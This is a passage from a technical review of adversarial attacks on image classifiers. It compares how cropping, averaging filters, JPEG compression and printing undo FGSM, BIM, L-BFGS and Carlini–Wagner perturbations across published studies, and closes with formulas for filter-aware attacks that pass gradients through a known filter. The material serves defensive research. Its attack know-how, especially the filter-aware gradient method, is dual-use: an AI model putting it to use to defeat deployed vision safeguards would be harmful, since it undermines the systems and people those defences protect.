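Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, tested cropping on ImageNet photographs. They call it foveation, after the fovea, the small part of the retina with the sharpest vision. They attacked AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG with both L-BFGS and FGSM, and counted an attack as successful only if the true class was no longer among the network's five highest-scoring classes. After computing each perturbation, they searched for the smallest scale at which it still worked, so here too FGSM perturbations had no fixed size.

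The L-BFGS perturbations were concentrated on the object in the picture, while the FGSM perturbations spread evenly over the whole image. This is because FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. Suppose the loss has a slope of 0.03 at a pixel on a dog and 0.001 at a pixel in the sky behind it. FGSM changes both pixels by ε. A plain gradient step changes the dog pixel 30 times as much as the sky pixel, and L-BFGS also builds its steps from gradients without reducing them to signs.

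The measure of size has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues' version of L-BFGS penalised the L1 size, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, so a change achieves the most for a given penalty where the slope is steepest. FGSM's L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so altering the sky doesn't reduce how much it can change the rest of the image.

Those background changes had little effect on accuracy. When Luo and colleagues kept only the part of the perturbation inside the box around the object, accuracy fell almost as far as with the whole perturbation. When they kept only the part outside, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. Both attacks showed this pattern.

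### Cropping to the object

Cropping an image around the object removes the perturbation in the background but keeps the part on the object, which has most of the effect. Cropping still weakens the attack because the software must resize the crop to fit the network's input, which moves and stretches the remaining perturbation. Luo and colleagues argue that networks are trained to recognise a dog at many positions and sizes, but not to respond in the same way to a perturbation that has moved.

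Cropping and resizing by interpolation is a linear filter, so the survival condition from the previous section applies. In those terms, they hypothesized that cropping lowers w·Hr, the effect of the perturbation, much more than it lowers the clean image's margin. Their measurements of the true class's score supported this, since cropping reduced the perturbation's contribution more than it changed the clean image's score.

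The next table gives top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring classes. Before cropping, it was about 1% or less for every attack.

| Network | Clean | Clean, cropped | L-BFGS, cropped | FGSM, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 81.9% | 78.0% | 72.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 87.4% | 89.4% | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| VGG | 85.4% | 91.2% | 82.6% | 68.6% |

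Cropping removes distracting background, which raises accuracy even on clean images. Luo and colleagues describe the recovery as almost complete, but they compare the cropped attacked images with uncropped clean ones. Accuracy on the cropped attacked images is lower than on cropped clean images, by 4 to 9 percentage points for L-BFGS and 10 to 23 for FGSM. These crops relied on boxes that people had drawn around the objects. With crops chosen by a model that predicts where people look, accuracy was 71% to 82% for L-BFGS and 67% to 73% for FGSM.

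Top-5 scoring makes the recovery look easier than it would be for a system that acts on a single label. Under this rule, a minimum-norm attack leaves the true class in about sixth place, just behind the fifth, so the crop may only have to raise it one place. Kurakin and colleagues also note that, in their tests, returning the true class to first place is the stricter requirement.

Recovery was much weaker when the perturbations had a set size. Luo and colleagues scaled both attacks to an average change of 5.3 per pixel value, apparently on the 0 to 255 scale, and cropped to the object again:

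| Network | L-BFGS, uncropped | L-BFGS, cropped | FGSM, uncropped | FGSM, cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 11.7% | 54.0% | 8.6% | 52.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 16.2% | 59.7% | 17.9% | 61.3% |
| VGG | 14.8% | 51.8% | 12.4% | 48.7% |

At the same average change, the two attacks survived cropping about equally well, although L-BFGS concentrated its changes on the object and FGSM spread them across the image. FGSM probably did better in the first table because its direction was less efficient. It needed a larger perturbation to fool the network, so more of the perturbation remained after cropping.

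Luo and colleagues also calculated how much larger each perturbation would have to be, in the same direction, to fool the network after the crop. Their results table lists factors of 14 to 26 for L-BFGS and 5 to 6 for FGSM. In the text, they report a factor of about 5 for L-BFGS and don't explain the discrepancy.

In one test, Luo and colleagues assumed the attacker knew the crop and computed perturbations on the cropped picture, which reduced accuracy to about 3% or less. They then moved the crop so that background filled about 12% of it, and accuracy returned to 77–83% for L-BFGS and 64–73% for FGSM. They argue that a defender can always switch to a crop the attacker didn't use. However, this attacker had prepared for only one crop, and one who prepared for many at once would be harder to defend against.

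### A 3×3 average

Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, mainly wanted to detect adversarial images, but also tried a mean filter on the ones they detected, which were ImageNet photographs attacked with L-BFGS. A 3×3 filter raised top-5 accuracy from almost zero to 73.0%, and a 5×5 filter to 68.0%, compared with 86.5% for the original photographs. Li and Li attribute the improvement to positive and negative changes averaging out. They also list 82.6% for cropping to the object, but this figure matches Luo and colleagues' result for VGG, so it doesn't come from a test on the same images.

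The 5×5 filter removes more of the perturbation in most cases, so its extra errors probably come from lost detail in the photographs. Li and Li don't report accuracy on filtered clean images, which would show whether this is the cause. The 73.0% figure also isn't the accuracy of a complete system, because a real detector would miss some attacked images and filter some clean ones by mistake.

Li and Li preferred L-BFGS to FGSM because it fooled the network on every image, with a confidence above 90%. Such high confidence does not rule out the idea that L-BFGS barely crosses the boundary. A softmax probability of 0.9 requires the winning logit to lead the runner-up by at least 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9), which can be a small lead in a network with large logits. Clean photographs had on average about one class with a logit above 20, whereas only about 1% of attacked ones had such a class.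 The attack had lowered the scores of the other classes even further, so a relatively low winning score still produced a high probability.

Carlini and Wagner retested the 3×3 filter with their own attack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). The filter undid the attack on 80% of the low-confidence images, which had an average L2 change of 2.05. Images made with a higher confidence setting still fooled the classifier after filtering, but needed about three times as much distortion. Carlini and Wagner also found that the filter undid FGSM attacks and described this as confirming Li and Li's result, although Li and Li's figure is for L-BFGS.

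### JPEG compression and the size of the step

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, used FGSM with fixed perturbation sizes, which lets us see how large a perturbation can be before compression no longer restores the original prediction. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet network from 2013, and compressed the images with JPEG at quality 75. OverFeat's top prediction was correct for 58% of the clean validation images.

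| ε (0 to 255 scale) | Accuracy when attacked | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 48% | 71% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 32% |
| 10 | 9% | 17% | 16% |

JPEG compression recovered most of the lost accuracy only when no pixel value had changed by more than one level. It recovered very little when values could change by up to 10 levels, which Dziugaite and colleagues describe as barely visible to an untrained eye.

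Dziugaite and colleagues started from the idea that natural images occupy a small part of the space of all possible images. Nearly all image collections consist of JPEG files, so compressing an attacked image might move it back towards that part. In the simplest version of this idea, JPEG images form a flat subspace, the perturbation is perpendicular to it, and compression projects the image back onto it. Compression would then remove the whole perturbation, whatever its size. The steep fall in recovery as perturbations grow counts against this version, and Dziugaite and colleagues write that they don't yet understand why JPEG works on small perturbations.

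JPEG's rounding would produce such a fall. At quality 75, the standard table rounds the strength of each of the 64 brightness patterns to a multiple of a fixed number, which ranges from 5 to 61 depending on the pattern. If the signs in the FGSM perturbation are roughly random, a budget of 1 usually changes a pattern's strength too little to survive the rounding on its own. With a budget of 10, the change is large enough for roughly a third of the patterns, mostly the coarser ones.

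Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether JPEG helps only because it adds noise. They took the changes that compression made to each attacked image, shuffled them among the pixels and added them to the attacked image instead. At a budget of 1, this lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, whereas real compression had raised it to 48%. The benefit therefore depends on where the changes are made.

### The same kind of test on newer networks

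These early experiments can't establish which attack is easier to filter out. They used different images, networks, filters and scoring, and only Luo and colleagues tested both L-BFGS and FGSM with the same process. The perturbations also differed in size, which can matter more than the attack method.

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) give a cleaner comparison of minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and JPEG at quality 25. Without JPEG, the minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner attack cut a vision transformer's accuracy to 0.5%, and PGD with a fixed budget of 8/255 cut it to 0.8%. With JPEG, accuracy was 99.5% under Carlini–Wagner but only 64.6% under PGD. The researchers suggest that the minimum-norm images were easier to repair because their perturbations were minimal.

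The effect of JPEG compression also depends on the network. On the same images, JPEG restored a ResNet-50's accuracy to 98.6% under the PGD attack. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found an even larger difference between networks on the full set of 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their filter-unaware attack was also PGD, and the table gives each network's accuracy when its input is first compressed with JPEG.

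| Network | Clean | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.3% | 65.7% | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Vision transformer | 74.8% | 36.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |

At an attack budget of 16/255, the transformer classified almost no images correctly even after JPEG compression. Someone who tested only the ResNet might therefore overestimate how well JPEG defends against attackers who don't expect it.

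Researchers still use the early design, though some draw more cautious conclusions from it. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that look at a screenshot and choose where to click. Untargeted attacks succeeded about 75% of the time on one model and 73% on another. JPEG at quality 75 or a light Gaussian blur cut these rates to below 21% and 17%. The paper cautions that this doesn't establish robustness against an attacker who takes the filter into account. Gu and Rigazio made the same point in 2014, noting that an attacker can pass the gradient back through a blur. In *Keep It Real*, the strongest JPEG-aware attack reduced the ResNet's accuracy at 4/255 from 65.7% to 5.2%.

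## One-step against iterative attacks under the same filter

Two studies each applied the same processing to one-step and iterative attacks, but they ranked the attacks in opposite orders. In their physical-world paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed and photographed attacked images and found that FGSM survived better than BIM. Khalid and colleagues ran attacked traffic signs through averaging filters and reported that BIM took stronger smoothing to neutralise than FGSM or L-BFGS. Other comparisons suggest that either order can occur, depending on the size of the perturbations, the strength of the filter and how the results are counted.

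### Printing and photographing

Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet images with FGSM, BIM and the iterative least-likely-class attack to fool Inception v3. They printed the clean and attacked versions on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and used QR codes in the corners of each page to straighten and crop the pictures. They deliberately took the photographs in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the distance or angle, because the variation could break any perturbation that depends on exact pixel values.

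Each combination of attack and budget had two sets of 102 images. One was a random sample. The other contained images that an attacker might pick after trying the attack on a computer. For each image in this second set, the network labeled the clean version correctly and gave the attacked version a wrong label with a probability of at least 0.8, with the true class outside its top five. The table gives the destruction rates, the share of successful attacks that photographing undid, for budgets on the 0 to 255 scale.

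| Attack | Images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | random | 61.1% | 46.7% | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| BIM | random | 71.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | random | 82.1% | 90.3% | 86.3% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | confidently wrong | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| BIM | confidently wrong | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class | confidently wrong | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

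FGSM had the lowest destruction rate and the least-likely-class attack the highest at every budget, in both sets of images. The order is the same if an attack counts as undone once the true class is back among the top five. But the samples are small, and the destruction rate leaves out every image on which the attack failed, so FGSM's 12.5% is based on only about 50 images.

That omission also favours FGSM, which fooled fewer images than the iterative attacks, and probably the easier ones. Accuracy over all the random images avoids this problem. These are the results at ε = 16:

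| Attack | Clean file | Attacked file | Clean photo | Attacked photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| BIM | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% |

On the whole, photographing the images did not change accuracy under FGSM, but it reduced the least-likely-class attack from almost total success to a modest effect. Each attack had its own random sample, so the fairest comparison uses the gap in accuracy between clean and attacked photographs. By this measure, FGSM was clearly stronger than BIM only at the largest budget, ε = 16, where the gap was 43 percentage points for FGSM and 24 for BIM. At ε = 8 it was 22 points for both. At ε = 4 and 2 it was only 3 or 4 points larger for FGSM, which means little with about 100 images.

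### The co-adaptation explanation

At ε = 16, FGSM images that fooled the network with high confidence survived photographing better than randomly chosen ones, with a destruction rate of 5.1% instead of 12.5%. For the iterative attacks, the high-confidence images survived less often, which an attacker would not expect. The destruction rate rose from 40.4% to 60.0% for BIM and from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack.

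Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods often reach very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" that photographing the image destroys. On this account, the attack tunes many small changes to one another and to the network, so they work only in that exact combination. In terms of the survival condition, such a perturbation has a large effect before filtering, but the filter passes only a small share of it.

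They also point out that the iterative attacks caused fewer errors in total on the selected images than on the random ones. This is weaker evidence than the rise in the destruction rate, because the random samples include images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and the destruction rate leaves those out. BIM at ε = 16 lowered accuracy on photographs more for selected images (33 points) than for random ones (24 points).

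The selection also produced image sets of unequal difficulty. At ε = 16, the network recognised 81.8% of the clean photographs in the FGSM set, 93.3% in the BIM set and 95.8% in the least-likely-class set. The FGSM images were therefore easier to misclassify even without an attack, which could explain part of the gap between 5.1% and 60.0%, but probably not most of it.

A simpler explanation is the size of the perturbations. The experiment used the same ε for both attacks, and at equal ε BIM usually makes a smaller L2 change than FGSM. The results at ε = 2 suggest that size matters. Kurakin and colleagues' rule gives BIM only two or three steps there, which allows little elaborate co-adaptation, yet the destruction rate on confidently misclassified images was 80.8% for BIM and 49.5% for FGSM.

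### Blur, noise and JPEG separately

Photographing an image changes it in several ways at once, so Kurakin and colleagues also applied simple transformations one at a time to 1,000 ImageNet images. At ε = 16, changing brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the successful FGSM and BIM attacks and less than 20% of the successful least-likely-class attacks. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression undid more, reaching 80–90% for the iterative methods. FGSM was again the most robust attack, and the least-likely-class method was the least robust. No transformation undid every attack.

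Xu and colleagues note that even JPEG at a quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of the successful FGSM attacks. They also criticise the experiment for not measuring how much the compression harmed clean images. Without that measurement, a low destruction rate could mean either that the perturbation survived or that the compression damaged the picture enough that the network would have misclassified it anyway.

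### The traffic-sign study

Khalid and colleagues used a VGG-type network with five convolutional layers, trained on German traffic signs. They define three threat models by where the attacker can change the image:

- Under threat model I, the attacker can change the image after the filter.
- Under threat model II, the attacker can change only what the camera or sensor is about to record.
- Under threat model III, the attacker can change the recorded image before it reaches the filter.

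The experiments combine models II and III into one case because the perturbation has to pass through the filter in both. In practice, a perturbation under model II would also have to still work after being captured by a camera, as in the photograph experiment.

All the attacks were targeted and covered five scenarios: a stop sign read as a 60 km/h limit, a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h, left turn as right turn, right turn as left turn, and no entry as 60 km/h. One filter replaced each pixel with an average over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 neighbouring pixels, and the other averaged over a radius of 1 to 5 pixels.

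Without a filter, all three attacks succeeded in all five scenarios. Filtering neutralised all three, although the network became less confident. Filtering had the strongest effect on L-BFGS, while BIM needed relatively strong smoothing. Top-5 accuracy over the whole dataset rose with smoothing up to 32 neighbours for one filter and a radius of 3 to 4 pixels for the other, then fell as the filters removed detail that distinguishes the signs. If the radius-based filter averages over a disc, a radius of 3 covers 29 pixels and a radius of 4 covers 49, in which case both filters peaked at a similar strength.

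### Problems with the reasons given

Khalid and colleagues explain BIM's resistance by saying that it "considers the feedback from the pre-processing". Standard BIM does not do this, as its formula contains no filter. Earlier in the same paper, they say that BIM's main limitation is that it ignores the pre-processing. They then present their own filter-aware attack as new, which would make little sense if BIM already took the filter into account.

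If the version of BIM tested received gradients or scores from the filtered system, the comparison was between one filter-aware attack and two filter-unaware ones, so BIM's better survival doesn't show whether iteration helped. If it didn't receive them, BIM may still have survived better, but for some other reason.

Their explanation for L-BFGS's weakness is no more convincing. They write that its optimisation depends heavily on sharp edges or sudden changes in the image, but nothing in the L-BFGS objective rewards sharp edges, and its perturbations are probably smoother than FGSM's. A better explanation is that L-BFGS stops as soon as the attack works. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes this argument about another minimum-norm attack, against which simple filtering is so effective partly because the attack changes the image as little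 as possible.

The ranking is hard to check because Khalid and colleagues state no budget for any attack and present most of the results as charts. Their printed formula for FGSM also multiplies the gradient by ε without taking its sign, though they mention the sign in the text. Without the sign, the perturbation would be quite different.

Their measure of the filter's effect has a flaw too. It takes the five highest class probabilities before and after filtering and adds up the differences. A confident network gives its top five classes nearly all the probability in both cases, so the sum can be close to zero even if the label changes. Suppose the network classifies an attacked stop sign as "60 km/h" with probability 0.95 before filtering and as "stop" with probability 0.90 afterwards, and the other four of the top five share the rest each time. The measure is then zero, even though the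 filter has undone the attack.

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021) repeated the averaging tests with FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM and two other attacks, one of which changes only a few pixels. Filtering raised top-5 accuracy from about 10% to as much as 89%, but accuracy fell again when the smoothing was too strong. They describe filtering as having a large effect on all four attacks, but don't rank the attacks. This time they write that most attacks ignore pre-processing, and they don't exempt the iterative one.

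### Stop signs at two distances

The closest independent check is *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017), an earlier study of the same three attacks on similar images. Lu, Sibai and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on German traffic signs and some photographs of American stop signs. They also attacked YOLO, a detector that finds and labels objects. They printed the attacked stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A sign covers fewer pixels from further away, so the photograph loses fine detail, much as it would under a low-pass filter. The destruction rates were as follows.

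| Target and distance | FGSM | BIM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 0.5 m | 70% | 60% | 90% |
| Classifier, 1.5 m | 22% | 67% | 100% |
| Detector, 0.5 m | 78% | 32% | 51% |
| Detector, 1.5 m | 82% | 86% | 93% |

On the classifier, L-BFGS was the easiest attack to undo at both distances, which agrees with Khalid and colleagues. BIM survived slightly better than FGSM close up, but FGSM survived much better from further away. On the detector, BIM also survived better close up, but the two were about level at 1.5 metres.

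Lu and colleagues suggest that each perturbation works best at a particular distance. The perturbations against the classifier were generally coarser than those against the detector, so they remained visible from further away. This could explain why the FGSM attack on the classifier became harder to undo when the camera moved back.

These numbers may be unreliable. The budget for FGSM was 51 on the 0 to 255 scale, more than three times the largest in the photograph experiment. Lu and colleagues attacked only 30 signs, and the classifier recognised about 30% of the clean prints at 1.5 metres. The three rates at that distance match 2, 6 and 9 signs out of 9, so the apparent advantage of FGSM over BIM may be a difference of only four signs.

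### Equal L2 size

The comparison by Guo and colleagues best separates the effect of the attack method from that of perturbation size. They set the average L2 norm of every attack's perturbations to 6% of the image's L2 norm. Their iterative attack takes ten sign steps, like BIM but without the limit on each pixel. They also enlarged the perturbations of two minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, to the same size.

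The study applied three filters to ImageNet images. Cropping averaged the network's predictions over 30 random crops of 90×90 pixels, each enlarged to 224×224. Total variation minimisation kept a random half of the pixel values and built the smoothest image that roughly fitted them. Image quilting rebuilt the picture from 5×5 patches of clean photographs, chosen to resemble the attacked image.

A network with ordinary training correctly classified 40% to 60% of attacked images after cropping, and 30% to 40% after either of the other two filters. Guo and colleagues then retrained a ResNet-50 on images processed by each filter and attacked the retrained networks, using gradients computed without accounting for the filter.

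| Attack | Cropping | Total variation | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool, enlarged | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner, enlarged | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

These figures are accuracies, so a lower one means that the attack kept more of its effect after filtering. The iterative attack did more damage than FGSM after cropping and quilting, but less after total variation minimisation. The type of filter can therefore change which attack does more damage when both are of equal size.

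The enlarged Carlini–Wagner attack did more damage than any other attack against cropping and quilting. Minimum-norm attacks are therefore not inherently easy to filter out. They are usually fragile largely because they change the image so little, as in Luo and colleagues' test of L-BFGS and FGSM at equal average change.

In another test, Guo and colleagues computed the attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 and tried them on the networks retrained with filters. The difference between FGSM and the iterative attack nearly vanished. With quilting, for example, accuracy on the retrained ResNet-50 was 65.5% under FGSM and 65.6% under the iterative attack. These results don't refute the photograph experiment, because an attacker limited to a fixed ε can't simply enlarge a BIM perturbation to FGSM's L2 size.

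### Light and heavy compression

Filter strength can also reverse the ranking. Aydemir and colleagues compressed attacked ImageNet images before Inception v3 classified them. They tested BIM only at a budget of 15 and FGSM at 10 and 20, so BIM can be compared with FGSM at a smaller and a larger budget. The table gives accuracy after JPEG compression, with fewer decibels meaning stronger compression.

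| JPEG compression | FGSM, ε = 10 | FGSM, ε = 20 | BIM, ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 26.6% | 1.6% |
| 31 decibels | 26.0% | 28.3% | 3.1% |
| 28 decibels | 31.9% | 28.3% | 22.9% |
| 25 decibels | 45.7% | 31.7% | 45.2% |
| 23 decibels | 41.5% | 36.1% | 39.3% |

BIM did far more damage than FGSM under light compression, and still did more at 28 decibels. At 25 decibels, it did only about as much damage as FGSM with a budget of 10. The pattern was very similar with JPEG2000, a newer format that uses wavelets instead of separate 8×8 blocks.

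Aydemir and colleagues report one result that doesn't fit the others. When they compressed the JPEG files as far as their software allowed, accuracy was 22.9% under BIM and about 38% to 40% under the two FGSM attacks. The BIM figure is the same as at 28 decibels, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Maximum JPEG2000 compression raised accuracy under BIM to 51.1%, close to the 52.3% under FGSM at ε = 10.

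An invented example shows how such a reversal can happen and why the destruction rate can hide it. Suppose the images' margins are evenly distributed between 0 and 10, and the filters don't change them. FGSM has an effect of 4 on every image, and BIM has an effect of 10. A light filter preserves 75% of FGSM's effect and 50% of BIM's, while a strong filter preserves 50% of FGSM's and 10% of BIM's.

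| Filter | FGSM errors | BIM errors | FGSM destruction rate | BIM destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% | – | – |
| Light | 30% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Strong | 20% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

With the light filter, BIM causes more errors than FGSM but also has the higher destruction rate, because more of its images fooled the classifier before filtering. Judged by destruction rate, FGSM withstands both filters better than BIM, but judged by accuracy, it does so only with the strong filter.

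### Iteration or the local gradient

Surviving an unexpected filter is a form of transfer, so tests of transfer between networks can help explain why BIM perturbations are often fragile. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) dispute the idea that iterative attacks generally transfer worse. They compared FGSM with an iterative attack that took five steps of size 5, both with a budget of 15 on the 0 to 255 scale. The iterative attack transferred better in 22 of 30 ordered pairs of ImageNet networks. The eight exceptions were all transfers from a VGG network to a network from another family, either ResNet or DenseNet.

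In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of steps to 100, with a step size of 1 and the same budget. For the two pairs of networks that appear in both experiments, the success rate rose from 58.7% to 62.2% for DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, and from 15.9% to 24.1% in the other direction. These small increases mean little, because the experiments may have used different random images, but they give no sign that taking many steps inevitably fits a perturbation too closely to one network.

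Wu and colleagues instead blame noise in the gradient. Even in a well-trained network, the gradient can change a lot between neighbouring images, and these local fluctuations are specific to that network. Their variance-reduced attack averages them out. At every step, it adds Gaussian noise to several copies of the current image, computes a gradient for each, and follows the sign of the average:

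G = (1/m)·Σ ∇J(x + ξⱼ), then x ← Clip( x + α·sign(G) )

Here ξⱼ is the noise added to copy j, and m is the number of copies, 20 in most of the tests. For a fair comparison, each attack used 100 gradients per image. The ordinary attack took 100 steps, while the variance-reduced one took five steps with 20 gradients each. Transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 was 50.1% with the ordinary attack and 80.6% with the variance-reduced one.

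For one image, they also split ResNet-34's gradient into the averaged direction and a remainder. A small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small change in the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change in the remaining direction had no effect on it. This is a small but direct demonstration of co-adaptation, in which part of the gradient works only on the network that supplied it.

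Wu and colleagues then tested rotation, Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and JPEG on images they had computed on DenseNet-121 and given to ResNet-34. The variance-reduced images had much lower destruction rates than the ordinary ones, although Wu and colleagues had used only Gaussian noise to compute them. The test combines a change of network with a transformation, so it doesn't isolate the filter's effect. But it suggests that the averaging that helps a perturbation transfer also helps it survive filters.

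### More recent comparisons and other filters

The iterative attack can do more damage than the one-step attack on a modern network. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber and colleagues ran FGSM and a ten-step version of BIM on Imagenette with the same budgets. At 8/255 without a filter, a vision transformer classified over 80% of images correctly under FGSM but only 1% under the iterative attack. JPEG compression at quality 25 raised accuracy under the iterative attack to 56%, which was still lower than accuracy under FGSM with no filter.

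FGSM probably did so little partly because Imagenette's classes are easy to tell apart. With a ResNet-50, the same compression removed almost all of the effect of both attacks, so they could not be usefully ranked. Accuracy under the iterative attack was 98% at a perturbation limit of 8/255.

The dataset also mattered in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), which adds random noise to an image before rounding or median filtering. The figures are accuracies on attacked images.

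| Dataset and filter | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 89.0% | 84.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2×2 median | 47.7% | 66.2% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 35.6% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet, 2×2 median | 53.4% | 62.5% |

Filtering undid BIM more easily than FGSM on colour photographs, but slightly less easily on digits. A smaller budget for BIM on the colour datasets would produce the same pattern, so these figures don't establish which attack is more resistant to filtering. On both colour datasets, the filters undid the minimum-norm Carlini–Wagner L2 attack more easily than either FGSM or BIM. Accuracy against it with the median filter on CIFAR-10 was 84% to 87%. On MNIST, rounding was less effective against Carlini–Wagner than against the other two, perhaps because it can make a few large changes instead of many small ones.

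The shape of a perturbation can matter more than the number of steps that produced it. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) tested attacks on classifiers of satellite and aerial images. JPEG compression at quality 50 sharply reduced the success of PGD and AutoAttack on most networks, while an attack that adds a smooth, fog-like pattern kept more of its success.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

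Unequal perturbation sizes could produce most of the reported differences. FGSM's perturbation had the larger L2 size in the photograph experiment, and FGSM had no general advantage in Guo and colleagues' tests at equal L2 size. Khalid and colleagues give no sizes. If they used a minimum-norm L-BFGS attack, a small FGSM step and a longer BIM run, the perturbations may have increased in size in that order, which is also the order in which they became harder to neutralise.

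Another difference is that FGSM and BIM were untargeted in the photograph experiment and targeted in the traffic-sign study. One step is often enough to move an image out of its true class, but it is a poor way to reach a chosen class because the direction towards that class changes along the way. BIM can correct its direction, reach the target class and continue until that class leads the others by a comfortable margin. This could make targeted BIM attacks survive the filter better than targeted FGSM attacks, even without feedback from the filter.

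A targeted goal can't be the whole explanation, because Kurakin and colleagues' least-likely-class attack was targeted and iterative, yet it survived least well. But its target class was usually very unlike the object in the picture. A 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign differ by one digit, and the features that separate them may be coarse enough to survive moderate smoothing.

A larger margin before filtering doesn't guarantee that an attack will still work afterward. Even when BIM made the classifier assign a wrong class at least 80% probability, most of the successful attacks failed after filtering.

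The model, image size and filter also differed. Averaging over 32 neighbours covers a much larger part of a small traffic sign than of an ImageNet photograph. Printing and photographing add noise, distortion and colour changes to the blur. Since the order of the attacks can change between light and heavy JPEG compression on a single network, two studies with different filters, networks and datasets could easily get different results even if both measured correctly.

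The photograph study's ranking is better supported than the traffic-sign study's. The photograph study gives its budgets and step rule, repeats the comparison at four budgets, and finds the same order with simpler transformations. Its result holds for the version of BIM it tested at equal ε, and is clearest at ε = 16. The traffic-sign study's finding that L-BFGS is the easiest to neutralise fits most other evidence on minimum-norm attacks. The study gives little reason to accept its ranking of BIM above FGSM, though that order is possible and Räber and colleagues' transformer results are a clearer example of it.

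### An experiment to settle the ranking

A decisive comparison would vary the size, the margin and the number of steps separately, using the same images.

1. Choose at least 1,000 images that the network labels correctly both with and without each filter. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 7 for 50 images.
2. Compute untargeted FGSM and BIM perturbations, and targeted versions aimed at the same class for each image. Include L-BFGS and a variance-reduced attack. None of the attacks should have any access to the filter.
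3. Compare the attacks at equal ε, then at equal L2 size, and then at an equal margin for the wrong class before filtering. In each comparison, run BIM with 5, 20 and 100 steps, adjusting the step length so that it can reach the full budget.
4. Apply mean, Gaussian and median filters and JPEG, each at several strengths, and record how much accuracy each setting costs on a separate random sample of clean images.
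5. For every image, record the label and the change in margin before and after filtering, so that the share of the effect that survives is known as well as the error rate.
6. Repeat everything on at least one convolutional network and one transformer, with small and large images.

The competing explanations predict different results. If BIM is fragile only because its perturbations are smaller, the gap between BIM and FGSM should close at equal L2 size. If the margin explains the gap, it should close when both attacks start with the same margin. If co-adaptation is the cause, BIM should lose a larger share of its effect than FGSM even at equal size and margin, and the variance-reduced attack should lose less than BIM.

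## Attacks computed through a known filter

People who say that adaptive attacks defeat filters often leave open what the attack adapts to. An attacker can adapt in at least three ways:

- recompute the gradient after every step, as BIM does, so that the perturbation follows the curve of the loss;
- use a larger budget ε or a higher confidence setting κ, so that more of the perturbation's effect is left after filtering;
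- run a filter-aware attack, which uses the gradient of the filter and classifier together.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) calls attackers "adaptive" if they know about the defence and "static" if they don't. By that definition, BIM run on the classifier alone is static, however many steps it takes.

### The gradient through a linear filter

Write u = Hx for the filtered image. Raising pixel j of the original by one unit raises pixel i of the filtered image by Hᵢⱼ, so the chain rule gives

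∂J(Hx)/∂xⱼ = Σᵢ Hᵢⱼ · ∂J/∂uᵢ

In matrix form, an attacker who includes the filter replaces ∇J(x) with

Hᵀ∇J(Hx)

Here ∇J(Hx) is the classifier's gradient at the filtered image. Hᵀ, the transpose of H, carries the gradient at each filtered pixel back to the input pixels that contributed to it. A mean filter or Gaussian blur weights neighbouring pixels symmetrically, so away from the edges Hᵀ is the same blur as H. The attacker therefore blurs the gradient, which leaves almost no gradient along patterns that the filter would remove and shifts the perturbation into patterns that the filter lets through.

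All three early attacks can use this gradient:

| Attack | Filter-aware version |
|---|---|
| FGSM | r = ε·sign(Hᵀ∇J(Hx)) |
| BIM | x ← Clip( x + α·sign(Hᵀ∇J(Hx)) ) |
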